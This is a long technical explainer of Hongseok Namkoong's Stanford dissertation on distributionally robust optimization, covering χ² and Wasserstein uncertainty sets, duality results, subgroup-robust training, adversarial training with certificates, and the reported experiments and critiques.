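# Hongseok Namkoong's dissertation "Reliable Machine Learning via Distributional Robustness"

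## What the dissertation is and the argument it makes

*Reliable machine learning via distributional robustness* is Hongseok Namkoong's 2019 doctoral dissertation in Management Science and Engineering at Stanford University. John Duchi and Peter Glynn supervised it, and Jose Blanchet and Benjamin Van Roy served on the committee. The dissertation is about machine learning models that have to work on data unlike the data they learned from. The usual way to train a model is to minimize its average loss on the training data. Namkoong instead studies procedures that minimize the model's worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the training data. This approach, which predates the thesis, is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO).

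### What an average can hide

Write $P_0$ for the distribution that generates the data, $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\ell(\theta;X)$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on a data point $X$. The natural aim is a small expected loss under $P_0$. Nobody knows $P_0$, though, only a sample $X_1,\dots,X_n$ from it, and so empirical risk minimization (ERM) puts the sample average in its place:

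$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;X_i).$$

ERM gives every observation the same weight, $1/n$, and is a well-founded way to get a low average loss. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2016) cites bounds showing that, with high probability, the expected loss exceeds the sample average by no more than terms that shrink as $n$ grows.

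A model can have a low average error and still do very poorly for some people. Suppose one model errs on 2 percent of cases from a group that makes up 95 percent of the data and on 40 percent of the remaining cases, for an average error of 3.9 percent. A second model errs on 4 percent of cases in both groups. Minimizing average error selects the first model.

*Distributional Robustness in Statistical Learning* (Namkoong, 2018), a talk given the year before the thesis, opened with real cases. Many search queries are rare, and a constant percentage of Google's queries each day are new, so quality of service depends on inputs that hardly affect the average. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images in 100 classes, a neural network averaged around 60 to 70 percent accuracy but did badly on certain classes. Underrepresentation does not explain the gap, because each class had the same number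 of training examples. A car that learned to drive in California may have to drive somewhere else. For demographic bias, Namkoong used the news organization ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its rate of false high-risk ratings was 44.9 percent for African American defendants and 23.5 percent for white defendants. The last case was adversarial images, which someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the model's answer. In the talk's example, a transparent film on a stop sign leaves a computer unable to see the sign.

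Namkoong put a more mundane problem ahead of all these. The makeup of a small sample depends partly on luck, so if you repeatedly draw six observations from four categories, the proportions will vary from sample to sample.

These problems have different causes. With six observations, the sample misrepresents a distribution that may be the right one to care about. Poor results on rare queries and on the weak CIFAR-100 classes could persist even with unlimited data, because they come from averaging over $P_0$ itself. Outside California, $P_0$ is the wrong distribution. $P_0$ may also assign zero probability to an adversarial image.

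The obvious remedy for the California problem is to use data from the place where the model will work, as domain adaptation methods do. But such data often don't exist. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot's vision system. Every task, environment and camera set-up produces a different target distribution, and engineers can identify these only after they have trained and deployed the model. This is the main argument for planning against a set of possible distributions instead of a single known one.

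### The worst-case objective

Let $\mathcal P$ be the uncertainty set, the set of distributions one wants protection against. DRO solves

$$\underset{\theta}{\text{minimize}}\ \ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;X)].$$

The supremum can be read as a maximum. A model's robust risk is its highest expected loss under any distribution in $\mathcal P$, and DRO chooses the model with the lowest robust risk. If $\mathcal P$ contains only the observed sample with equal weights, DRO is the same as ERM.

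Almost by definition, if the model is later applied to data from any distribution in $\mathcal P$, its expected loss there is at most its robust risk, and the DRO solution has the smallest such bound. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) acknowledge in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the formula alone doesn't ensure that the robust model will beat the ERM model under a shift other than the worst one in the set, and that the robust model typically performs somewhat worse on average. Ideally the protection would hold around $P_0$, but the computation has to use a set around the sample. Much of the mathematics in the thesis papers bounds the resulting difference.

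Worst-case optimization over distributions has a long history in operations research, and Namkoong's talk credits Scarf (1958), Delage and Ye (2010) and Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013), among others. According to *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016), Delage and Ye built uncertainty sets from the mean and covariance of the data, and Ben-Tal and colleagues proposed the reweighting version that Namkoong's first results analyse. An earlier Columbia dissertation, Kang's *Distributionally Robust Optimization and its Applications in Machine Learning*, had already connected DRO to machine learning by showing that a class of DRO problems contains several established learning algorithms, including the square-root Lasso, a form of penalized regression.

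So the template itself is not new. In the talk, Namkoong observed that risk aversion is standard in operations research, economics and finance, while statistics and machine learning still mostly optimize the average case. He asked whether these two fields could be risk-averse too. Answering that requires knowing how much data the robust procedures need, how to compute them at scale and what their solutions guarantee.

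### Two distances on three data points

Much depends on the choice of $\mathcal P$, which the dissertation defines as a ball containing all distributions within some radius $\rho$ of a central one. Namkoong measures distance in two ways, which give very different balls.

An f-divergence measures how much one distribution reweights another. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\int f\!\left(\frac{dQ}{dP}\right)dP,$$

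where $dQ/dP$ is the factor by which $Q$ raises or lowers the probability that $P$ gives to a point. With $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ this is the χ²-divergence, the version in Duchi and Namkoong's work on variance. Around a sample, as they point out, the resulting ball contains only distributions on the observed points.

Suppose a model has losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a sample of three points, so its average loss is 2. If the points can be reweighted within a fixed χ² radius of 1/12, the worst case gives them weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the robust risk is 7/3, or about 2.33. At a radius of 1, all the weight can go on the third point, which raises the robust risk to 3. A larger radius can't raise it further, because no point in the sample has a higher loss.

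The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. One first chooses a cost $c(z,z')$ for moving a unit of probability from $z$ to $z'$. Then

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{\pi}\int c(z,z')\,d\pi(z,z'),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the transport plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. A transport plan is a complete account of how much probability goes from where to where. Let the cost be the squared distance, and let the loss continue to equal the value at points outside the sample. With a fixed radius of 1/4, the worst case moves every point up by half a unit, to 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the robust risk is 2.5. None of those points is in the sample. An f-divergence ball around the sample does not contain this distribution at any radius. At a fixed radius of 4 the points move up by two units and the robust risk is 4, higher than any loss the model incurred on the data.

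The reverse inclusion is easier, because a large enough Wasserstein ball contains the reweighted sample. With weights 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, that sample is at a Wasserstein distance of 1/3 from the original, since an optimal plan moves a sixth of the probability from 1 to 2 and another sixth from 2 to 3. The two radii are in different units, however, so a value of $\rho$ that is cautious for one distance may not be cautious for the other.

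In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) draw a practical distinction between f-divergences and Wasserstein balls based on support, the set of points to which a distribution gives probability. f-divergences are effective when the support stays fixed, while Wasserstein balls allow a degree of robustness to unseen data. For example, reweighting photographs taken in sunshine cannot produce a photograph of a snowy road. But moving points requires a transport cost that captures which points are really alike, and pixel distance can be a poor choice for images. Adding colour to a greyscale picture changes its pixels a great deal but barely affects its content. Volpi and colleagues therefore measure the cost on features that the neural network has learned.

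### The three parts and the papers behind them

The dissertation's abstract describes three parts. The first concerns generalization from limited data, where robustness to small perturbations of the sample gives a better balance between approximation and estimation error and also yields confidence intervals. The second concerns uniform performance across subpopulations. It gives lower bounds on what any procedure can achieve and efficient procedures that reach them, then extends the method to partial covariate shifts, in which only the distribution of some input features changes. The third uses Wasserstein distances to address adversarial perturbations of the inputs of smooth neural networks and domains absent from the training data.

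The abstract doesn't name any papers, so I inferred the match below from their subjects and dates. The publication details and prizes come from Namkoong's curriculum vitae (2025).

For the first part:

- Namkoong and Duchi, in *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences* (NeurIPS 2016), gave a solver that costs nearly the same as ordinary stochastic gradient training.
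- Duchi and colleagues' *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016, in a journal in 2021) supplied the confidence intervals and won the student paper award of the INFORMS Applied Probability Society in 2018.
- Duchi and Namkoong's *Variance-based regularization* (2016, in a journal in 2019) connected robust risk to the variance of the loss. Its conference version won a best paper award at NeurIPS 2017.

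For the second part:

- Duchi and Namkoong's *Learning Models with Uniform Performance* (2018, in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021) contains the bounds for worst-case performance across subpopulations.
- *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, by Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang, was a runner-up for best paper at ICML 2018. Its place in the thesis is the least certain, because the abstract does not mention repeated training.
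- Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* (in a journal in 2022), control the worst loss over all subpopulations above a certain size, and probably underlie the material on partial shifts.

For the third part:

- Sinha and colleagues' paper on adversarial training (2017) was a full oral presentation at ICLR 2018, a distinction for 2 percent of submissions.
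- Volpi and colleagues presented the work on unseen domains at NeurIPS 2018.

Namkoong did not always give the three themes equal weight. The abstract of a talk with nearly the same title as the thesis, *Reliable Learning via Distributionally Robustness*, is entirely about subpopulations.

### What the parts have in common

All three parts use the worst-case objective above, and all rely on duality to make it solvable. As it stands, the objective calls for a search over infinitely many distributions for every candidate model. Duality replaces that search with a minimization over one or two numbers. For f-divergences, Duchi and Namkoong take the following formula from earlier work by Ben-Tal and colleagues and by Shapiro:

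$$\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\inf_{\lambda\ge0,\ \eta}\left\{\mathbb E_P\!\left[\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell-\eta}{\lambda}\right)\right]+\lambda\rho+\eta\right\},$$

where $f^*(s)=\sup_t\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. In the χ² case it simplifies to

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\sqrt{1+2\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E_P[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}+\eta\right\},$$

in which losses below the threshold $\eta$ count as zero. For the three-point sample with $\rho=1/12$, the best threshold is $\eta=0$ and the formula returns 7/3, as before.

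The Wasserstein counterpart, which the talk credits to Blanchet (of the thesis committee) and Murthy, is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_Q\Big[\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,Z)\}\Big]\right\}.$$

Here each data point moves to wherever the loss minus $\gamma$ times the transport cost is greatest. In the example with $\rho=1/4$, the minimum is 2.5, at $\gamma=1$. Both right-hand sides are averages over the original distribution, so in practice one can compute them from the sample.

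The f-divergence and Wasserstein problems are similar, but no single theorem in these papers covers both. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the f-divergence problem is convex for any radius. With Wasserstein balls and deep networks, finding the worst $z$ is intractable in general, so Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ and solve the penalized problem instead of prescribing a radius. Duchi and colleagues obtain confidence bounds at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$ for f-divergences, and contrast this with an existing Wasserstein guarantee at a rate of $n^{-1/d}$, which is very slow when the dimension $d$ of the data is large.

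Namkoong uses a different uncertainty set for each danger. To guard against chance variation in the sample, he uses an f-divergence ball of radius $\rho/n$, which shrinks as data accumulate because sampling error does too. The ball has a fixed radius $\rho$ when the danger is poor performance on subgroups, because a minority stays a minority as more data of the same kind arrive. He uses a Wasserstein ball for inputs outside the training data.

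Matching each danger to a set is a modelling judgement. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an important open question, and offer heuristics that use variation within the training data as a proxy for future shifts. There was even less guidance on the larger choice between the two distances. Namkoong listed "When should we use divergence- vs. distance-based?" as future work in 2018, and the abstract of the finished dissertation gives no rule for deciding.

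## Training against reweighted data: sampling error and neglected groups

The same reweighting computation addresses both sampling error and poor performance on minority groups, with a radius of $\rho/n$ for sampling error and a fixed $\rho$ for minority groups. Throughout, $D$ is the χ²-divergence, with $f(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$.

### A shrinking radius penalizes variance

Let a model's losses on the sample be $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, with mean $\bar\ell$ and variance $s^2$, and let $p_i$ be the weight on observation $i$. The condition $D\le\rho/n$ is then the same as $\sum_i(p_i-\tfrac1n)^2\le 2\rho/n^2$. Since the weights sum to one,

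$$\sum_i p_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i\left(p_i-\tfrac1n\right)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\ \le\ \bar\ell+\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}}{n}\cdot\sqrt{n}\,s=\bar\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}.$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and it becomes an equality when the weights rise in a straight line with the loss:

$$p_i=\frac1n\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}\right).$$

Suppose there are 100 losses, 80 of them 0 and 20 of them 1, so the mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With $\rho=2$, each loss of 0 gets a weight of 0.009 and each loss of 1 gets 0.014, which raises the risk from 0.20 to 0.28.

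The formula is exact as long as it makes no weight negative. Otherwise, Duchi and Namkoong show that the true robust risk is lower by at most $2M\rho/n$, where $M$ is the range of the losses.

Maurer and Pontil had already proposed adding a variance penalty to the training objective, but the penalized objective is generally not convex, even when the loss is, and it was unclear how to minimize it. For example, if the loss is $|\theta-X|$ and $X$ is equally likely to be any whole number from −2 to 2, the standard deviation of the loss has several local minima in $\theta$. Robust risk is convex whenever the loss is, because it is a maximum of weighted averages of the loss with non-negative weights.

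Requiring nonnegative weights also removes a perverse incentive. The derivative of the variance-penalized objective with respect to $\ell_i$ is the $p_i$ in the formula above. When $p_i$ is negative, the model can lower this objective by doing worse on an observation it handles well. Robust risk uses only nonnegative weights, so increasing a loss never lowers it.

In return for the penalty one gets a guarantee. With high probability, the expected loss of the robust solution is at most

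$$\inf_\theta\left\{\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;X)]+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\ell(\theta;X))}\right\}+\frac{C\rho}{n}$$

for a constant $C$. If some model has both a low expected loss and a low variance, the excess loss therefore falls at nearly $1/n$ instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

Duchi and Namkoong construct a case where ERM is that much slower. The task is to estimate the median of a variable that is 0 with probability $1/\sqrt n$ and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. For $n\ge20$, ERM has an excess loss of at least $1/\sqrt n$ with probability at least 8.8 percent. The robust estimate has an excess loss of at most $45\log n/n$ with probability at least $1-4/n$. They admit that the example is contrived. The constant is also large, so $45\log n/n$ drops below $1/\sqrt n$ only at around 330,000 observations.

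The penalty can also do harm. In smooth problems with a single best parameter, the robust estimate has the same asymptotic variance as the ERM estimate but an added bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$. This bias is largest where the variance of the loss changes quickly with the parameter, and it vanishes for a correctly specified linear regression with Gaussian noise.

A guarantee that holds over all models with $d$ parameters requires $\rho$ to grow like $d\log n$. This choice is cautious, as the bound held every time in a simulation with a nominal 95 percent guarantee.

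### Confidence intervals, and where they fail

The shrinking ball also yields a confidence interval for the lowest expected loss any parameters could achieve. The upper end is the lowest robust risk, and the lower end is the lowest average loss over all choices of parameters and permitted weights. The lower end is hard to compute, so Duchi and colleagues replace it with a simpler estimate that gives the interval the same coverage in large samples.

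Their divergence is twice $D$, so their setting for 95 percent coverage, 3.84, becomes $\rho=1.92$ here. The variance formula then gives $\bar\ell\pm1.96\,s/\sqrt n$, the textbook interval for a mean. For a one-sided 95 percent upper bound, $\rho$ is about 1.35.

So to first order, the method's interval is no narrower. But it needs no separate variance estimate, and it never goes below zero when the loss can't be negative. The method requires a unique optimal solution, and its coverage is exact only as $n$ goes to infinity.

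In small samples the intervals can be badly wrong. Duchi and colleagues tested nominal 95 percent intervals on simulated data:

- For a portfolio of 20 assets, the interval contained the true value in 75.16 percent of trials at $n=20$ and 95.48 percent at $n=2{,}000$. The ordinary normal interval managed 89.2 percent at $n=20$.
- Another problem with light-tailed data gave 30.1 percent at $n=20$ and 93.73 percent at $n=2{,}000$.
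- The hardest case was conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average of the worst given fraction of losses, for heavy-tailed data. Coverage was 29 percent at $n=20$, still only 54.07 percent at $n=2{,}000$, and reached 94.2 percent at $n=100{,}000$. The normal interval covered the true value in at least 93 percent of trials at every sample size.

Duchi and colleagues blame remaining optimism in the upper limit. A reweighted average can't exceed the largest observed loss, so the upper limit is too low when a sample happens to miss the tail. For heavy-tailed losses and modest samples, the normal interval is safer than the one from reweighting.

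### The Reuters test

The largest experiment with this procedure used 804,414 Reuters news articles. Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers to label each article with any of four categories, using a tenth of the articles for training and the rest for testing. Economics was the rarest category, with about 15 percent of the articles. The table gives the share of Economics articles that the classifier found (recall) and the share of its Economics labels that were correct (precision).

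| $\rho$ | Radius $\rho/n$ | Recall, % | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0 | 67.56 | 89.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 70.39 | 87.81 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 72.36 | 87.58 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 76.78 | 86.56 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 79.71 | 74.80 |

At $\rho=100{,}000$, recall on Economics, the rare category, rose by nine points, and precision over all four categories rose from 92.70 to 94.16 percent. At $\rho=1{,}000{,}000$, precision on Economics fell sharply.

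A radius of 1.2 is large for a sampling-error correction on a training set of 80,000 articles. The best results came from a ball large enough to shift weight heavily onto the articles with the highest losses, so they are better evidence for the procedure's other use, improving performance on neglected groups.

### A fixed radius covers every large enough group

Suppose that a group makes up a share $\alpha$ of the population, and that the model will one day serve only that group. Relative to the training distribution, no data point's probability rises by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$. Call this factor $L$. It averages 1, so the average of $L^2$ is at most $1/\alpha$, and

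$$D=\tfrac12\left(\mathbb E[L^2]-1\right)\le\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1\alpha-1\right).$$

A ball of radius $\tfrac12(1/\alpha-1)$ therefore contains every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the population. Nobody has to name the groups or record who belongs to them. The radius is 0.5 for a group that is half the population, 2 for a fifth, 4.5 for a tenth and 49.5 for one percent.

For the 100 losses from before, a radius of 0.5 gives a robust risk of 0.6. This is more cautious than it needs to be, because the worst half of the sample, with 20 losses of 1 and 30 losses of 0, averages only 0.4. CVaR gives exactly 0.4, whereas the χ² ball also allows reweightings that more than double a point's weight. At a radius of 2, the worst-case reweighting puts all the weight on the 20 losses of 1, and the robust risk reaches its maximum of 1.

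Duchi and Namkoong analyze a simple case in which several groups have different means and the model estimates a single number with squared loss. If 90 percent of people are centred on 0 and 10 percent on 10, an estimate of 1 gives the lowest average loss. Applying CVaR to a smaller and smaller worst fraction of the data, which requires no group labels, moves the estimate to 5, where the larger of the two groups' losses is as small as possible.

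### What the protection costs in data

How much data the protection takes depends on how fast $f$ grows. Duchi and Namkoong study the family

$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},\qquad k>1,$$

where $k=2$ gives $D$. A smaller $k$ charges less for very large weights, so a ball of the same radius includes more extreme distributions. With $k^*=k/(k-1)$, the excess robust risk shrinks at the rate

$$n^{-1/\max(k^*,\,2)}$$

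up to logarithmic factors, for bounded losses. No procedure can do better in the worst case, because the robust risk may hinge on an event so rare that the sample barely contains it.

For $k=2$ the rate is the usual $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the error takes four times as much data. For $k=1.5$ the rate is $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes a thousand times as much, compared with a hundred times for $k=2$.

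Even at $k=2$, protecting small groups requires a lot of data. When the radius is set to protect groups that make up a share $\alpha$ of the population, the lower bound is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(\alpha n)}$. Protecting one percent of the population with 100,000 observations is therefore about as hard as solving an ordinary problem with 1,000. These are worst-case rates, but for a given distribution and a sufficiently smooth problem, the fitted parameters still converge at $n^{-1/2}$.

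### Typewritten digits and dog breeds

In the digit experiment, Duchi and Namkoong replaced a small part of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten training digits, with typewritten ones. They didn't mark which digits were typewritten in the training data. The table shows error rates on typewritten test digits for ERM and for DRO with a fixed radius of 50.

| Typewritten share of training data, % | All digits: ERM | All digits: DRO | Digit 9: ERM | Digit 9: DRO |
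|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.35 | 16.78 | 30.12 | 25.98 |
| 0.1 | 12.14 | 10.40 | 21.95 | 17.03 |
| 0.17 | 11.05 | 9.48 | 19.00 | 10.83 |
| 1 | 6.01 | 5.18 | 10.73 | 5.81 |
| 1.67 | 5.07 | 3.82 | 9.35 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 0.61 | 3.44 | 0.59 |

Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 0.1 to 0.2 points. A radius of 50 formally covers groups that make up at least about one percent of the data, but smaller groups also benefited. When the training data contained no typewritten digits, there was nothing relevant to reweight. The overall gain was slight in that case, and the error rate on the digit 6 rose from 35.63 to 38.39 percent.

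The dog experiment had 120 breeds with 100 training images each, and counted a prediction as correct if the right breed was among the model's top five. Accuracy on the hardest breed was 17 percent with DRO and 3 percent with ERM. DRO also raised average accuracy from 28 to 38 percent, which a trade-off between easy and hard breeds would not explain. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that part of the effect is plain regularization, and say that it is hard to draw conclusions. Reweighting may also simply have offset a class imbalance, because they trained a separate classifier for each breed against all the others, with 100 positive examples and 11,900 negative ones.

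To choose $k$ and $\rho$, the dissertation suggests sorting the data by outcome $Y$ into five equal groups, holding out a fifth of each, training with various settings, and keeping the model that performs best on its worst held-out group. If a small sample from a worse-off group is available, one can tune on that instead. In a simulation, 100 such observations were enough to choose settings that worked well for a still more extreme group absent from the training data. Neither method guarantees good performance under the shift that actually occurs.

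### Solving the problem at scale

The gradient of the robust risk is a weighted sum of the gradients for the individual observations, using the worst-case weights. Computing these weights exactly requires all $n$ losses and roughly $n\log n$ operations at every step, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent uses only one observation, or a handful, per step.

Namkoong and Duchi's 2016 solver avoids this problem by updating the weights along with the model. At each step it draws an observation with probability equal to its current weight and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on that observation. It then raises the observation's weight according to the loss and moves the weights back into the ball. Moving them back changes all $n$ weights, but a tree-shaped data structure can store the change without rewriting each one, so a step takes $O(\log n)$ time. For a million observations,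 $\log_2 n$ is about 20. The solutions have low accuracy by the standards of numerical optimization, but Duchi and Namkoong consider them good enough for statistical purposes.

### Shifts in only some inputs, and users who leave

The ball around the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes includes some implausible shifts. Suppose the 20 losses of 1 in the running example come from random label errors, equally likely for every kind of input. No group of people is then worse off than any other, but a radius of 0.5 still gives a risk of 0.6, because the ball includes distributions that put more weight on the mislabelled cases themselves.

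Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong's *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* allows only the distribution of chosen inputs $X$ to change. The loss is first averaged over everything else, and the worst case applies to that average:

$$\inf_\eta\left\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;X,Y)\mid X]-\eta\big)_+\Big]+\eta\right\}.$$

This is CVaR applied to the expected loss at each $X$. In the example, every input has an expected loss of 0.2, so the worst case is also 0.2.

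A dataset often has just one outcome for each value of $X$, so there are no repeated outcomes to average. The paper assumes that the expected loss varies smoothly with $X$, which lets nearby observations stand in for repeated ones, and minimizes a convex upper bound. The guarantee weakens when there are many input variables, because each observation then has few near neighbours. The user must also decide in advance which input variables may shift.

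Hashimoto and colleagues' *Fairness Without Demographics* applies the χ² ball to a problem that develops over repeated rounds of training. If a speech recognizer works badly for non-native speakers, some of them stop using it. The next round of training data then has fewer of them, and the next model serves them worse. They prove that ERM can amplify a disparity in this way even from a fair starting point. DRO limits the minority's expected loss in each round without group labels, provided that the minority's share stays above the $\alpha$ used to set the radius. In a text-autocompletion task, DRO also improved satisfaction among minority users.

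### Three objections

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, find that for f-divergences it largely does not. If each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, a classifier with error rate $p$ has a robust risk of $p+\sqrt{2\rho\,p(1-p)}$ at a fixed radius $\rho$, capped at 1. This risk depends only on $p$ and increases with it, so DRO ranks classifiers just as ERM does.

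In the earlier example, one model errs on 2 percent of a 95 percent majority and 40 percent of the minority, and another errs on 4 percent of both. At a radius of 9.5, which corresponds to groups of 5 percent, their robust risks are 0.883 and 0.894, so DRO picks the first model despite its errors on the minority. The ball contains every sufficiently large group, including the group of all the people a model gets wrong, so spreading errors evenly between the majority and the minority does not lower the robust risk.

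The usual reply is that models are trained on logistic loss and similar substitutes, not error counts. These losses vary in size, so reweighting does change a linear model, as the Reuters results show. In an experiment on predicting where an HIV enzyme cuts proteins, DRO reduced the error rate on the rare class from 18.79 to 14.65 percent even though average logistic loss went up. Duchi and Namkoong could not explain this. Hu and colleagues extend their result to common substitute losses, but for models flexible enough to fit any pattern. DRO makes a difference when a limited model can fit some cases better only by fitting others worse. Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust and ordinary solutions are the same in a correctly specified linear regression with symmetric, single-peaked noise.

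Large neural networks are close to the flexible extreme. A network that fits every training example has almost no loss on any of them, so reweighting them barely changes the average loss. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) found this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, even with known group labels. The networks did well on all groups in training but failed on some in testing. Stronger regularization or early stopping restored much of the benefit of reweighting. The digit experiment avoided the problem by retraining only a constrained final layer on fixed features.

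The remaining objection is that DRO can give too much weight to bad data. If a corrupted record changes one of the 80 losses of 0 in the running example to 10, that record has a weight of 1 percent under ERM. Under DRO with a fixed radius of 0.5, it has a weight of 10 percent and accounts for three quarters of the robust risk. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, found DRO unstable on large real datasets and traced this partly to outliers. To reduce the effect of outliers, they leave out a small fraction of the highest losses before taking the worst case. But a rare group that the model serves very badly also produces the highest losses, and if the group is small enough, this step removes it from the calculation.

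## Training against altered data: adversarial inputs and new domains

Reweighting a sample cannot add a missing input, because it only multiplies that input's probability, which is zero. Some divergences that penalize large weights less, such as total variation, have a generalized form that allows new inputs. But *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* (Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst case can then put all the new probability on whichever input has the highest loss anywhere. Divergences ignore how far a new input is from the data, so they treat a slightly altered photograph and pure static as equally new. In a Wasserstein ball, moving probability from a photograph to a slightly altered copy uses less of the radius than moving it to static. Throughout, $\rho$ is a fixed radius.

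### From distributions to single points

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove the Wasserstein duality formula given earlier. It makes the robust risk over a ball around a baseline $Q$ the smallest value of $\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_Q[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]$ over all $\gamma\ge0$, where

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\}.$$

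The easy half of the proof follows from the definition of $\phi_\gamma$, which implies that moving a point from $z_0$ to $z$ gives a loss of at most $\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)+\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Averaging over a transport plan with expected transport cost at most $\rho$ then bounds the expected loss by $\mathbb E_Q[\phi_\gamma]+\gamma\rho$ for any $\gamma$. The hard half is showing that the best $\gamma$ makes this bound equal to the worst-case expected loss. Their theorem needs only mild continuity conditions and a finite average loss under $Q$.

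The multiplier $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of transport. It replaces the shared limit on transport, so each data point can now be treated separately.

The transport cost has to grow at least as fast as the loss, or the robust risk is infinite at every positive radius. For example, suppose the loss is $\tfrac12z^2$ and the cost is $|z-z_0|$. Moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ by a distance $\rho/\varepsilon$ has a total cost of only $\rho$, but it adds at least about $\rho^2/(2\varepsilon)$ to the expected loss, which grows without bound as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

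Blanchet and Murthy also work out the worst-case probability of an event, which comes from moving the points closest to the event first. Applied to classification errors, this approach avoids the objection of Hu and colleagues that f-divergence balls rank classifiers by error rate alone. Suppose two classifiers each err on 4 percent of cases. For the first, another 10 percent of cases are at a distance of 0.1 from an input it gets wrong, and all the others are farther away. For the second, every correctly classified case is at a distance of 1 from the nearest error. If the radius limits the average distance moved to 0.01, their worst-case error rates are 14 and 5 percent, whereas an f-divergence ball would give them the same robust risk.

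### The training algorithm

Sinha and colleagues fix $\gamma$ in advance and minimize the average of $\phi_\gamma$ over the training data. Each step of their algorithm has three parts:

1. Draw a training example $z_0$.
2. Starting from $z_0$, take gradient steps in $z$ that increase $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$, until $z$ is close to the maximum.
3. Update $\theta$ by an ordinary gradient step, using the loss at the altered point instead of at $z_0$.

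The gradient of $\phi_\gamma$ is the gradient of the loss at the worst point. That point depends on $\theta$, but the gradient needs no correction for this because a small shift in $z$ at a maximum has no first-order effect on the value. In classification, the transport cost of changing a label is infinite, so only the inputs move. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

The second part is harder because gradient ascent can stop at a peak that is not the highest. A smooth loss and a large $\gamma$ prevent this. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss then curves upward by at most $L$, and subtracting the penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|z-z_0\|^2$ adds a downward curvature of $\gamma$. If $\gamma>L$, the loss minus the penalty curves downward everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly.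 But a large $\gamma$ penalizes movement heavily, so this works only for small amounts of robustness.

The smoothness requirement also restricts the choice of network. Networks often use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so they have a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst point for such networks is NP-hard, and they recommend smooth alternatives such as exponential linear units (ELUs). With a smooth loss and a large enough $\gamma$, the algorithm approaches a stationary point of the penalized problem at the usual $1/\sqrt T$ rate after $T$ steps, apart from a fixed error due to inexact searches for the worst point.

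### The certificate

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the robust risk, which Sinha and colleagues call a certificate. Suppose there is one data point, $z_0=1$, with loss $\tfrac12z^2$ and cost $\tfrac12(z-1)^2$, and let $\gamma=3$. The search maximizes

$$\tfrac12z^2-\tfrac32(z-1)^2.$$

Setting the derivative $z-3(z-1)$ to zero gives $z=1.5$. The loss there is 1.125 and the penalty is 0.375, so $\phi_3=0.75$. The move has a transport cost of 0.125. With the radius set to that value, the certificate is $3\times0.125+0.75=1.125$, which equals the robust risk.

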